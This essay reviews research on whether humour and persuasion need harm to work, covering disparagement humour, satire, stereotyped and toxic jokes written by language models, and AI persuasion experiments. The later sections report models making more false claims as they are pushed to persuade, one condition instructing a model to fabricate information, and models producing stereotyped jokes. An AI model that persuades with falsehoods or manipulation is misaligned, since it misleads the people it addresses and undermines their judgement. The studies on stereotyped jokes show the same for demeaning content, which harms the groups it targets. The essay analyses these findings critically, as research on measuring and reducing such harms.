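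Rice recently tested whether people who dislike a joke's target also enjoy the damage the joke does. Rice asked 194 Americans to imagine a university seminar where the professor shows memes about either Joe Biden, then president, or people from Florida. Half imagined a video class of more than 100 first-year students, and half imagined a one-to-one meeting. Participants who disliked Biden found the Biden memes funnier, though their attitudes explained only about 10% of the differences in amusement. Attitudes to Biden had no reliable connection with amusement at the Florida memes.

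Rice had expected people who disliked Biden to enjoy the memes more in front of the large class, because the mockery could influence more people. Audience size made no detectable difference. This is some evidence against the idea that people enjoy the damage itself, but the test was weak because participants only imagined the class and the sample was slightly smaller than the 208 Rice had planned for.

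A correlation between dislike and amusement can arise in two ways. The insult may make the joke funnier to people who dislike the target, or it may add nothing for them and only offend people who like the target, who then enjoy the joke less. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to give each group a version of the joke with the insult removed. The tea experiment came close to this, since it included people with no grudge and a condition with no spill, and in that experiment dislike did add some amusement.

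People may also laugh at a rival group because doing so makes their own group look better. Ferguson and Ford, in *Disparagement humor*, compare the Freudian and superiority theories with social identity theory, in which people draw part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to. They consider social identity theory a promising direction for research. A joke that works this way needs a group to look down on, but a sports rival may serve as well as an ethnic minority.

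### What disparaging jokes do to listeners

In *Social Consequences of Disparagement Humor*, Ford and Ferguson (2004) propose a prejudiced norm theory to explain the effects of such jokes. Prejudiced people usually hide their views for fear of criticism. Listeners who go along with a disparaging joke stop being serious and tacitly agree that, in this company, discrimination is nothing to get upset about. Prejudiced listeners are more likely to go along with it, and they then treat the agreement as permission. The joke can have this effect without changing anyone's beliefs, and Ford calls it a "releaser" of prejudice in Newswise's *Sexist Humor No Laughing Matter, Researcher Says*.

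In one test, Ford and colleagues asked 101 non-Muslim Americans to imagine working in a clothing shop where the staff swapped jokes. Some participants read jokes that mocked Muslims, some neutral jokes, and some serious remarks that made the same points as the anti-Muslim jokes. All then read about a manager who keeps a new Muslim employee away from customers because of her burqa. The researchers asked them how ashamed and self-critical they would feel if they had done what the manager did.

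After the anti-Muslim jokes, the more prejudiced participants expected to feel much less bad about it than the less prejudiced ones did. The standardised slope was −0.63, compared with −0.17 after the serious remarks and −0.07 after the neutral jokes, and neither of the latter two differed reliably from zero. Other raters had judged the anti-Muslim jokes and the serious remarks about equally disparaging, at 3.22 and 3.19 on a nine-point scale, so the humour seems to have made the derogatory content more harmful.

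Sexist jokes have similar effects. Ford reports in The Conversation that men with more hostile attitudes to women were more tolerant of gender harassment after hearing sexist jokes. In an earlier experiment, Ford (2000) found that such jokes had a weaker effect when he told people to interpret them as they would a serious message. That supports his explanation but doesn't help a comedian much, because an audience that takes every joke seriously won't laugh much.

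Changing the joke's target is more promising. Ford's group chose jokes about gay people, jokes about racists and neutral jokes that 28 raters found about equally funny. Their average ratings were 3.05, 2.82 and 3.15 on a nine-point scale. The researchers then asked 162 white heterosexual students to divide a budget cut among student organisations, and told them the university would consider their recommendations. After the anti-gay jokes, students with more anti-gay prejudice imposed larger cuts on a gay and lesbian organisation. Jokes about racists didn't lead students who disliked racists to impose larger cuts on an organisation for the advancement of white people.

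Ford and colleagues attribute this to how settled society's attitude toward the target is. Most people already think it's fine to despise racists, so a joke about them doesn't make it more acceptable. People agree less about whether prejudice against gay people is wrong, so a joke can lead someone who already feels that prejudice to show it.

The equal ratings show that a joke without a vulnerable target can be as funny as these jokes that have one. They don't show that insults never make a joke funnier, because the researchers chose jokes with matching ratings and none scored well. Changing the target can also fail to protect the original group. In another experiment, 205 non-Muslim Americans played prison wardens and decided how much access prisoners should have to things like fresh food and visits. Participants prejudiced against Muslims gave Muslim prisoners less access after jokes about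 Muslims, and also after jokes about terrorists. The terrorist jokes didn't mention Muslims, but a stereotype links Muslims with terrorism.

All this evidence concerns what people do or imagine doing within minutes of hearing a joke. A longer experiment with political cartoons found that a single exposure lowered trust in politicians only briefly, and that a week of cartoons had no effect. The brief drop could equally be due to the cartoons' humour or their political content.

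### Satire and its targets

A satirist usually wants to damage somebody's standing, so a loss of reputation isn't always a harm to avoid. If a minister has taken bribes, damaging the minister's reputation may be the satire's purpose. The concern is damage beyond what the criticism itself would do.

Hooria Jazaieri and Derek Rucker (2025) compared satire with direct criticism. Young (2025), in *Satire “sharpens the blade” of criticism*, describes how they collected 40 YouTube videos, each either satirising or directly criticising a celebrity. One pair, a comedy sketch and a press conference, concerned the American footballer Tom Brady, whom critics accused of having footballs deflated. Each of 1,311 participants watched one video. Participants found the satirical videos no more critical than the direct ones, but those who watched satire rated the target's reputation slightly lower than those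 who watched direct criticism.

A sketch and a press conference differ in many ways, so the later experiments are more informative. According to Kellogg Insight's *Does Satire Soften the Blow of Criticism?* (2025), nearly 300 people saw a photograph of the football manager José Mourinho with a satirical headline about his sackings, a direct one, or none. His reputation was lowest among those who saw the satirical headline. The researchers got the same result with a fictional person, so the effect doesn't depend on what people already think of a celebrity.

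Jazaieri and Rucker think satire does this by making the target seem less human. In another experiment, 185 people rated Mourinho's capacity to act intentionally, think and feel emotion, and those who had seen the satirical headline gave lower ratings. The researchers also analysed 10,455 comments on the original videos and found fewer words about human qualities under the satirical ones. That difference could reflect the different topics of a sketch and a press conference, but an experiment with 477 people provides better evidence. They watched clips about Kevin Burns, a former chief executive of the e-cigarette company Juul, and then imagined either a relaxed, friendly meeting with him or an outdoor scene. Satire did more damage than direct criticism among those who imagined the outdoor scene, but not among those who imagined meeting Burns.

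If the effect holds outside the laboratory, a programme could reduce the extra damage without changing the satire, for instance by following a sketch with an ordinary interview with its target. But a friendly interview might also undo some of the criticism the target deserved.

Exaggeration plausibly causes both the humor and the harm. Jazaieri told DW, the German broadcaster, that satire distorts its target into a caricature, whereas criticism deals with specific actions or statements. An impression of a vain politician is funny partly because it leaves out everything except the vanity, and that omission also makes it easy to see the politician as less than a person. The experiments don't establish that exaggeration is the shared cause, because the satirical and direct versions also differed in other ways.

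A substitution test could compare satire that exaggerates a person with satire that exaggerates what the person did. Kellogg Insight quotes a headline from the satirical newspaper The Onion, "Tesla Lays Off Entire Team Behind Brakes," which makes a business decision look absurd without caricaturing anyone. If such jokes are as funny as caricatures and do no more damage than plain criticism, satirists can exaggerate freely as long as they exaggerate what people do. The test could also vary tone, which *Humor Works in Funny Ways* (LaMarre, Landreville and colleagues, 2014) treats as a key influence on how people process political humour. *From Punchlines to Punches* (2023), a meta-analysis of 33 studies, separates light-hearted satire from acerbic satire.

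Exaggeration can also hide who the target is. On *The Colbert Report*, Stephen Colbert played a pompous conservative commentator. *The Irony of Satire* (LaMarre, Landreville and Beam, 2009) examined how 332 people understood him. Liberals and conservatives found him about equally funny. But liberals tended to think he was joking, while conservatives were more likely to think he only pretended to joke, meant what he said, and disliked liberalism.

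Many viewers, then, found the joke funny even though they saw a completely different victim. This suggests that the humour didn't depend on humiliating conservatives in particular. Superiority theory could still explain the result, because each side may have felt superior to a different target. It also means that a satire can be very funny and still spread the opinion it was meant to ridicule.

### Can a moral flaw make a joke better?

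Philosophers have argued about whether a joke or a work of art can be better because of something morally wrong with it. Gaut, whose essay supplied the light-bulb joke, argues that it can't, a view he calls ethicism. On his view, a joke is meant to make people amused at its target. If it does so by encouraging contempt that the target doesn't deserve, that response isn't warranted, and to that extent the joke fails as a joke. The viciousness always counts against it, though its wit may outweigh that flaw and make it very funny overall.

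Noël Carroll's *Moderate Moralism* (1996) makes the more limited claim that a moral flaw damages a work when it keeps a morally sensitive audience from responding as the work requires. Carroll mentions *American Psycho*, which Bret Easton Ellis meant as a satire on the 1980s. The murders kept many readers from finding it funny. This fits McGraw and Warren's experiment, in which churchgoers were less amused because the norm mattered to them. But if a flaw puts nobody off, Carroll's argument gives no reason to think the work worse, whereas Gaut's still does.

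Daniel Jacobson, in *In Praise of Immoral Art* (1997), thinks that moralists confuse whether it is wrong to laugh at something with whether it is funny. It may be wrong to laugh at a priest's slip of the tongue during a funeral, but the slip is still just as funny. Gaut therefore has to show that viciousness is a reason to find a joke unfunny, not just a reason to avoid laughing. Jacobson also argues that the same feature makes some jokes both offensive and funny, so nobody could remove the flaw and keep the joke.

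Matthew Kieran's *Forbidden Knowledge* (2003) gives another reason why a flaw might help. A work that gets people to briefly share a bad attitude may teach them something about it that they couldn't learn without sharing it. A joke might show a decent listener how enjoyable contempt can be. Anne Eaton's *Robust Immoralism* (2012) defends a similar conclusion using fictional villains whom audiences come to admire.

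The main objection to these immoralists, as philosophers call them, is that the flaw itself doesn't make the work better. James Anderson and Jeffrey Dean (1998) had made the same kind of objection to Gaut and Carroll. They argued that one feature can make a work both immoral and bad as art without the immorality making it bad as art. Applied to Jacobson's offensive jokes, the objection is that the offence and the laugh share a cause. Jacobson may be right that deleting the offensive part ruins the joke, but a harmless substitute may still work, like the spies in the light-bulb joke.

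Kieran's argument is harder to answer with a substitute, because people have to adopt the bad attitude to learn from it. Even so, a comedian could get the audience to laugh at a cruel stereotype and then show them what they had laughed at. They would learn the same lesson without the act as a whole endorsing the cruelty. Kieran could reply that an audience that knows the comedian's methods will expect the reversal and never really share the contempt.

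Some jokes seem to be funny because telling them is wrong. A best man who mentions the bride's former boyfriends gets a laugh that he wouldn't get if everyone felt free to mention them. Benign violation theory explains this, since the guests have to see him break a norm to find the joke funny. But the guests can only respond to what they believe, so if he had secretly asked the bride's permission, they would gasp and laugh just as loudly even though he would have wronged nobody.

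Experiments can't settle the whole dispute, because Gaut and Jacobson disagree about what deserves a laugh, and experiments measure only whether people laugh. They can test whether a joke needs a moral flaw to make people laugh. Zillmann and Bryant planned their tea spill, and lukewarm tea would presumably have been just as funny, so nobody had to suffer. But the participants believed a woman was in pain and enjoyed it, and Gaut would object to that enjoyment. The jack-in-the-box without the spill got much less of a laugh.

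## Do language models need stereotypes to be funny?

OLMo-2 7B, a small open language model, finished one joke with a pun on "bar", which can mean a standard or a pub counter. The joke also relied on the stereotype that the Irish drink too much. The pun needs a character who drinks, but not an Irish one. Dogra and colleagues collected this joke and about 15 million others to find out whether language models become more harmful when they try to be funny. Stereotypical and toxic (hateful or abusive) jokes got higher humour scores, though the average difference is smaller than the paper's abstract suggests.

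### Ten thousand unfinished jokes

The setups came from r/Jokes, a Reddit forum where users vote for jokes they like. Dogra and colleagues ran a classifier over more than 540,000 jokes to find the stereotypical ones, deleted their punchlines, and dropped any setup the classifier still flagged. They then sampled 10,000 of the remaining setups. A stereotype in a finished joke therefore probably came from the model's punchline. But every setup came from a joke that was originally stereotypical, so the models probably stereotyped more often than they would on ordinary requests.

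Six models each wrote five punchlines for every setup. They were three sizes of OLMo-2, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and two models from Mistral. All date from 2024 or early 2025 and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may behave differently. In a second condition, the researchers told the models to speak exactly like one of 50 famous comedians, such as Robin Williams or Joan Rivers.

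Two programs rated how funny the results were. One was a humour scorer that the researchers trained to predict the logarithm of a joke's upvotes. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.5 with the real values on forum jokes held back from training. The other was a large language model that sorted jokes into "not funny", "amusing" and "hilarious". It also graded stereotyping and toxicity on three-point scales, and specialised classifiers assessed both separately.

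| Share of jokes | No persona | Comedian persona |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical, according to the classifier | 54.9% | 59.1% |
| Stereotypical, according to the language model | 57.8% | 58.7% |
| Toxic, according to the classifier | 70.9% | 75.8% |
| Toxic, according to the language model | 34.6% | 39.3% |

The comedian personas raised toxicity by about five percentage points on either measure, but the classifier's overall toxicity rates were twice the language model's. The classifier may be catching veiled insults that the language model misses, or flagging harmless jokes. The benchmark *Harm or Humor* (2026) could help settle this because it labels whether a joke is harmful separately from whether the harm is explicit.

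### How much funnier were the harmful jokes?

For each setup, Dogra and colleagues took the punchline with the highest humour score of the five. These scores averaged 0.834 for jokes without a stereotype, 0.869 for subtle stereotypes and 0.891 for strong ones, a rise of about 7%. The rise from non-toxic to severely toxic jokes was similar, from 0.844 to 0.900. The abstract's figure of 10% to 21% fits the largest gains for individual models, not the average. The scale is logarithmic, so the 0.057-point difference between no stereotype and a strong one corresponds to about 6% more upvotes if the logarithm is natural and 14% if it is base 10.

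The researchers argue that this is a matched comparison because each model wrote five punchlines for the same setup. But only one punchline per setup went into the averages. The researchers are therefore comparing stereotypical punchlines for some setups with clean punchlines for others, and the setups that attract stereotypes may simply be better. A matched comparison would use all five punchlines and compare the stereotypical ones with the clean ones for the same setup.

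Memorisation could also explain why stereotypical jokes tend to get higher humour scores, even if none of the jokes needed a stereotype to be funny. The forum is public, so the models may have been trained on some of its jokes. A model that reproduces the original punchline will usually produce a stereotypical joke, because the researchers took the setups from stereotypical jokes. That joke will probably also be better than an improvised one. The humour scorer was trained on the same forum, and its training data may have included that joke and its upvotes.

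Subject matter may also explain part of the difference. OLMo-2 13B's jokes with gender stereotypes scored 0.780 on average, compared with 0.669 for jokes unrelated to any of the groups studied. Jokes that mentioned one of these groups without stereotyping it averaged 0.746, so most of the advantage could come from the subject. Jokes with racial stereotypes scored lowest, at 0.612.

The language model's ratings cover all the punchlines, not just the best of each five. The shares in the middle column below are approximate because they are calculated from published averages.

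| Language model's label | Share of jokes | Rated hilarious |
|---|---|---|
| No stereotype | 42% | 68.7% |
| Subtle stereotype | 42% | 67.9% |
| Strong stereotype | 16% | 80.9% |
| Not toxic | 65% | 62.1% |
| Mildly toxic | 13% | 90.5% |
| Severely toxic | 21% | 83.0% |

Jokes with subtle stereotypes were rated "hilarious" about as often as jokes with none. Jokes with strong stereotypes were rated "hilarious" more often and "amusing" less often, but about 12% were "not funny", much the same as for jokes with no stereotype. The figure for subtle stereotypes was about 8%. Across all the jokes, humour had a correlation of 0.10 with stereotyping and 0.21 with toxicity, so they account for about 1% and 4% of the variation in the ranking.

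These figures allow a rough estimate of how much humor would be lost without the harmful jokes. The language model rated about 70% of all the jokes hilarious. If each stereotypical joke were replaced by one as good as the average clean joke, that share would fall to 68.7%, a loss of less than two percentage points. Replacing the toxic jokes likewise would reduce it to 62.1%, a loss of about eight points. Both estimates assume that the replacements would do as well as the existing clean jokes and that the model's humor ratings are accurate. The same model also judged toxicity, so if it tends to treat rudeness as a sign of comedy, the eight-point loss is an overestimate.

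### Surprise and uncertainty

Incongruity theory traces humour to broken expectations, so Dogra and colleagues measured how far the models expected their own punchlines. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible token a probability. Let p_i(w) be the probability of token w at position i, and let y_i be the token that the model chose there. For a punchline of n tokens, the uncertainty U and the surprisal S are

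U = −(1/n) Σ_i Σ_w p_i(w) ln p_i(w)

S = −(1/n) Σ_i ln p_i(y_i)

Suppose three tokens are possible at some position, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The uncertainty is 1.04 whichever token the model generates. The surprisal is 0.69 if it generates the most likely token and 1.39 if it generates either of the others.

Average uncertainty rose from 2.74 for jokes without a stereotype to 2.93 for strongly stereotypical ones. With natural logarithms, this is like choosing among 19 equally likely tokens instead of 15. Dogra and colleagues conclude that harmful cues widen the range of plausible punchlines. But the causation could run the other way, since an open-ended setup allows more punchlines of every kind, including stereotypical ones. The higher uncertainty could also have inflated the humour scores. If two setups produce equally funny punchlines on average, the best of five will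 tend to be funnier for the setup with more varied punchlines.

The researchers had expected safety training to make stereotypes improbable and therefore surprising. Surprisal rose with stereotyping in the Llama and Mistral models, from 2.65 to 2.75. In the OLMo models it fell from 2.83 to 2.76, mainly because of the largest, OLMo-2 32B, where it fell from 2.85 to 2.70. That model's stereotypical jokes scored higher for humour than its clean ones even though their wording was more predictable, so surprise, at least as measured by the model's own probabilities, can't explain the higher scores.

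Dogra and colleagues take the low surprisal as a sign that stereotypes are built into what these models have learned about jokes. They acknowledge that stereotypes may be just as predictable in ordinary prose. They could check this by repeating the measurement on text that isn't meant to be funny. Surprisal would also be low if the models were recalling punchlines.

### A loop between writers and scorers

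The paper mainly warns about a "bias amplification loop". Forum users upvote some harmful jokes, and a scorer trained on those votes learns to give similar jokes high scores. Developers then use the scorer to choose which jokes to show people or use to train the next model. The next model writes more harmful jokes, which also get high scores. A language model used as a rater can have the same effect if it has learned similar preferences from its training text.

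The researchers measured the scorers' preferences but didn't retrain any models, so the loop is a prediction. Their results can be used to estimate how fast it might run. Toxic jokes made up about 35% of all the jokes and 42% of those rated hilarious. Suppose a developer trains a new model on the hilarious jokes alone, and 42% of its jokes are toxic. If the developer repeats this and the rater's preferences don't change, 58% of the jokes will be toxic after three rounds. Strong stereotypes would spread more slowly, from 16% to about 18% in the first round.

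This would happen even if toxicity did nothing to make people laugh. In that case, correcting the scorer would slow the loop without making the jokes worse.

### Asking a model not to offend

Dogra and colleagues also asked models to complete the jokes "without being offensive", and reported the results for two of them.

| Model | Stereotypical: before → after | Toxic: before → after |
|---|---|---|
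| OLMo-2 13B | 60.9% → 51.6% | 48.2% → 46.3% |
| Mistral 8B | 60.9% → 43.9% | 27.1% → 26.1% |

This is only a partial removal test, because much of the harm remained and the models wrote new punchlines instead of editing the old ones. More importantly, the paper reports no humour scores for the new jokes, so we still don't know how much humour, if any, is lost by reducing the harm, even for these two models.

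The changes in toxicity are too small to interpret. Without the request, the language model rated 33.3% of the Mistral model's jokes toxic in the main experiment and 27.1% in the baseline here. That six-point difference is larger than the one-point change when the request was added.

The researchers suggest that for many setups the models are unlikely to produce a joke that is funny without being toxic. That may be true of some setups, but about 65% of the jokes in the main experiment were already non-toxic, and the language model rated 62% of those hilarious. The models may also have failed to recognise their own jokes as offensive. A clearer request, with examples of what to avoid, would help to separate the two explanations.

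### Do people prefer the harmful jokes?

Dogra and colleagues checked their results against human taste using data from *Getting Serious about Humor* (Horvitz, Chen and colleagues, 2024). In that study, three models turned serious headlines into satire, and ten American students rated the results, with three ratings for each headline. Dogra and colleagues then had another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, look for stereotypes. Their reported percentages correspond to the following counts.

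| Model that wrote the satire | Stereotypical, among headlines people found funny | Stereotypical, among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9 of 44 | 6 of 38 |
| GPT-4 | 8 of 39 | 5 of 55 |
| Mistral Instruct | 8 of 34 | 10 of 65 |

For all three models, the funny headlines were stereotypical more often than the others. Overall, 21% of the funny headlines were stereotypical, compared with 13% of the rest. If stereotypes and funniness were unrelated, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the 8% figure makes it look, because the models rewrote many of the same headlines.

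Toxicity was about equally common in the two groups, at 85% and 84%. However, Llama also rated about 82% of the original serious headlines toxic, so its ratings may reflect grim news rather than abuse.

The models weren't very good at satire either. The students found 45% of GPT-4's headlines at least slightly funny, compared with 68% of headlines from *The Onion*. The comparison favors *The Onion*, which prints fewer than 3% of the headlines its writers propose, while the models' headlines weren't filtered this way. Still, the models' reliance on stereotypes is poor evidence about what good satire needs, because their own satire was weak.

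Human-written jokes show a different pattern. For HaHackathon, a 2021 competition in which research teams built programs to predict how funny and offensive a text is, the organisers collected 10,000 texts, 8,000 from Twitter and 2,000 from a collection of short jokes. About 20 Americans rated each text. Those who recognised it as a joke rated how funny it was, how offensive it would be to people in general, and how much it offended them personally.

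Meaney, Wilson and colleagues analysed 121,622 of these ratings in *Don't Take it Personally* (2022). Funniness correlated at −0.13 with general offence and −0.19 with personal offence, so more offensive jokes tended to be rated slightly less funny. The link was stronger for women than for men and grew stronger with age. Among men, funniness was almost unrelated to general offence but fell as personal offence rose.

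In one joke, the teller claims to help blind kids and then explains that "blind" was a verb. On average, women rated it 2.2 for general offence and 1.3 for humour, while men rated it 0.17 and 2.0. Men were more offended and less amused than women by a joke about two condoms passing a gay bar. Meaney and colleagues picked these jokes because men and women disagreed about them, so they aren't typical, but they show why it matters whose ratings are used to train a humour scorer. If developers train a scorer only on men's ratings, it is unlikely to learn to mark down a joke for offending people in general.

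In *When humour hurts*, Merlo, Chulvi and colleagues (2023) compared the least offensive quarter of the HaHackathon jokes with the most offensive quarter and found a correlation of −0.27 between humour and offence, though leaving out the middle of the range normally makes a correlation look stronger. They also found that words such as "I" and "me" made up 7.1% of the words in the inoffensive jokes and 3.5% in the offensive ones, while "they" was about twice as common in the offensive ones. One possible substitution is therefore to make the teller the butt of the joke.

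The same people rated humour and offence, and annoyance may have lowered their humour ratings, so these negative correlations don't show that offence makes jokes less funny. Researchers could reduce this bias with the existing data by splitting each joke's raters into two groups and comparing one group's humour ratings with the other's offence ratings. McCauley's cartoon studies used separate groups and found that aggression and funniness rose together, though aggression in a cartoon isn't the same as offence.

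The HaHackathon results also do not directly contradict those of Dogra and colleagues, who studied different jokes and measured stereotypes and toxicity instead of offence. But the HaHackathon results make it risky to use a language model's preference for toxic jokes as a substitute for human taste.

### What does it take to remove the joke?

A stricter way to find out what makes a text funny is to change as little of it as possible. West and Horvitz (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Satire, or "Paper on Computational Humor Accepted Despite Making Serious Advances"*, built an online game for this purpose. Players received a headline from *The Onion* and tried to make it pass for real news with the fewest possible changes. Other players then judged whether the new version was serious. A player's reward was

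R = √(r · s),

where r is the average rating for seriousness and s is the similarity to the original, both between 0 and 1. A headline that was completely serious but kept only a quarter of the original would earn 0.5, and an unchanged headline that fooled nobody would earn nothing.

Players produced 2,801 edited versions of 1,191 headlines, and a third of the edits changed just one word. One player made "God diagnosed with bipolar disorder" serious by replacing God with Bob Dylan. West and Horvitz analyzed 254 successful edits that replaced a single phrase. In 68% of them, the original and the replacement differed in status (for example, a god and a singer, or a museum and a jail). Only 10% contrasted violence with its absence, and 7% contrasted obscene with clean.

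West and Horvitz call the usual mechanism a false analogy. The headline equates two things that share some property, even though an obvious difference makes the comparison absurd. God and a person with bipolar disorder may both seem unpredictable, but nobody can diagnose God. A writer can use the same mechanism to compare a soft drink to a fine wine. In West and Horvitz's example, Pepsi has a good vintage thanks to an outstanding harvest of high-fructose corn.

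This shows that satire often works without violence or obscenity, but it is weaker evidence about stereotypes. The headline about God depends on the belief that people with bipolar disorder are unpredictable, and the edit left "bipolar disorder" in place. An edit that destroys a joke shows one part the joke needed, but the unchanged words may be just as necessary. The status contrasts can also demean people. In one headline, a local bar comes out as gay, where the serious version has a football star.

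West and Horvitz suggest using the same game to study other properties by asking players to remove rudeness or sexism instead of humour. If other players then rated how funny the edited jokes were, the game would become a large removal test. Language models could supply some of the edits. The students judged 49% of the *Onion* headlines edited by GPT-4 to be real news, compared with 33% of those edited by human players. However, Horvitz and colleagues had asked GPT-4 to remove the humour, and when they gave it offensive jokes, it removed the offence too. For a removal test, it would have to remove only the offence.

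## Does persuasion have to cost accuracy?

Persuasion works by changing what people believe, so the harm most often coupled with it is falsehood. A joke can rest on a falsehood without misleading anyone, because the audience doesn't have to believe it. In Plato's *Gorgias*, written more than 2,300 years ago (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1925), Socrates gets Gorgias, a teacher of rhetoric, to agree that rhetoric produces belief without instructing anybody. They agree that a speaker can't teach a crowd about a difficult subject in a short time, but he can make it believe him. If the crowd knows nothing about medicine, he will be more convincing than a doctor, even if he knows no medicine himself. Socrates goes on to call rhetoric a branch of flattery.

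Plato's student Aristotle replied that rhetoric is the art of finding the available means of persuasion in each case. He thought an honest speaker and a sophist, who argues to deceive, have the same ability and differ only in purpose. He also thought that true and just things naturally tend to prevail over their opposites, so when a good case loses, the speaker is to blame.

Experiments can test claims from both positions. Plato's view implies that ignorance doesn't make a persuader less effective, while Aristotle's implies that accuracy should help. Aristotle's appeal to purpose is less helpful with a language model, because training that rewards persuasion makes the model more persuasive without giving it an honest purpose.

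### Sorting persuasion by how it works

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, classify persuasion by its mechanism. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage people's ability to decide for themselves. Rational persuasion can still end badly, as when a good argument leads someone to cook a nutritious meal for a child with an unknown allergy. But manipulation does harm whatever the outcome, because it interferes with a person's judgement.

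El-Sayed and colleagues rank the mechanisms by risk, so that developers know which to tackle first. They rank deception and manipulative strategies such as fearmongering highest, personalisation lowest, and cherry-picking (telling people only the facts that suit the argument) in between.

They admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. In their example, a fitness coach cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. Even a single technique can be hard to classify. Suppose a chatbot gives thirty true facts in favour of a policy. This is rational persuasion if the reader weighs each fact, but it exploits a mental shortcut if the reader only notices how many there are. Most of the experiments measure whether the individual claims are true, which is easier to check.

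### More claims, and more false ones

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Most talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

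Each model received one of eight instructions at random. When told only to be as persuasive as possible, models shifted opinion by 8.3 points on average. When told to provide plenty of high-quality facts and evidence, they shifted it by 10.6 points, or 27% more. Telling a model to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's views before arguing, worked less well than telling it only to be persuasive.

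GPT-4o then extracted 466,769 checkable claims from more than 91,000 of the conversations, and a version of it with web search rated the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. 81% of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

The instructions that produced more claims also produced more persuasion, and each extra claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, though the data were compatible with values from 0.05 to 0.99. Because the researchers assigned the instructions at random, differences between participants can't explain this pattern. But an instruction to give evidence may change a model's tone and structure as well as the number of claims.

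Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. When instructed to provide facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. Under the other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. The instruction to provide facts therefore led to about twice as many true claims, but more than four times as many false ones. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell similarly, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

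Training had mixed effects. In one method, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift a participant's opinion. The persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and the reward model picked one. In another, imitation training, they fine-tuned models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations.

| What changed | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
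|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model picks the replies (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitation training (Llama models) | +0.3 | +4.9 |
| Instruction to use fabricated information (Llama 3.1 405B) | −0.7 | −2.5 |

The persuasion figures in the last two rows could easily be due to chance. The first row compares two versions of a commercial model, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what changed between them.

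The reward model's 2.3-point gain doesn't fit neatly with the idea that persuasion depends mostly on the number of claims. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points per claim accounts for about 0.35 points, so it must have been selecting for something else as well.

### Do the false claims do any of the persuading?

Two explanations fit the fall in accuracy. Falsehoods may be more convincing than facts because a model can invent exactly the evidence its argument needs. Or a model that has to make many claims may make more false ones, even if the false claims are no more persuasive than true ones.

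The instruction to fabricate is an addition test, and its result favours the second explanation, because it made Llama's claims less accurate without making them more persuasive. However, it raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which is one extra false claim in every four conversations of ten claims each. Even if a falsehood were several times as persuasive as a fact, so few of them would hardly change the average persuasive effect.

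Hackenburg and colleagues also compared all the conditions in their experiments using a regression of the form

attitude change = c + a · (all claims) + b · (inaccurate claims).

In this equation, one more accurate claim adds a points, while one more inaccurate claim adds a + b, because it also counts towards the total. So b measures how much more an inaccurate claim adds than an accurate one. The researchers found no sign that false claims persuade better than true ones, since b was not significantly above zero in any of the experiments, but false claims may still persuade. Conditions with many claims also tended to have many false ones, which makes it hard to estimate a and b separately.

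Imitation training provides the clearest evidence that accuracy can improve somewhat with little or no loss of persuasion. It raised the share of accurate claims by almost five points, and judging by the reported figures, any loss of persuasion was probably smaller than 0.2 points. Accuracy may have risen because some of the copied conversations came from a more accurate model, but the researchers didn't test this.

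Together, these results suggest that falsity is a by-product:

*falsehoods ← push for more claims → more claims → persuasion*

Nobody has shown why pushing a model to make more claims produces falsehoods. The model may run out of well-known facts and start guessing, in which case looking things up would help. It may also have learned in training that a confident statistic earns a higher rating than a vague one, in which case the developer would need to change how responses are rated.

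The results also don't show that developers can simply delete the false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues picked the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, instructions and training.

| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Shift among people who initially disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
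| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Inaccurate claims | 16.0% | 29.7% |

The most persuasive conversations each contained between six and seven inaccurate claims. If a claim adds 0.3 points whether or not it is true, deleting these would reduce the shift in opinion by about two points, from 15.9 to 13.9, while replacing them with true claims would leave the shift unchanged. Substitution is the fairer test because deletion removes the claims' persuasive effect along with their inaccuracy.

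### Slowing the model down

A later set of experiments changed the number of claims more directly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested several models against people, including 56 elite competitive debaters, and found that the models were more persuasive. The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words.

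The researchers then limited the models to the debaters' speed and length. The models went from making about 37 claims per conversation to 12 and became 4.2 points less persuasive, which put them level with debaters who had received extra coaching. This is an imperfect removal test on the volume of information, because participants also enjoyed the slower conversations less and felt less well understood.

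If the missing claims caused the whole drop, each one accounted for about 0.17 points. At that rate, deleting the false claims from the most persuasive conversations in the 2025 study would have reduced their persuasive effect by closer to one point than two.

The number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion between the 13 conditions in this analysis. The number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75%, as we would expect if the inaccurate ones were also persuading people. Participants couldn't tell which persuaders were less accurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had made things up.

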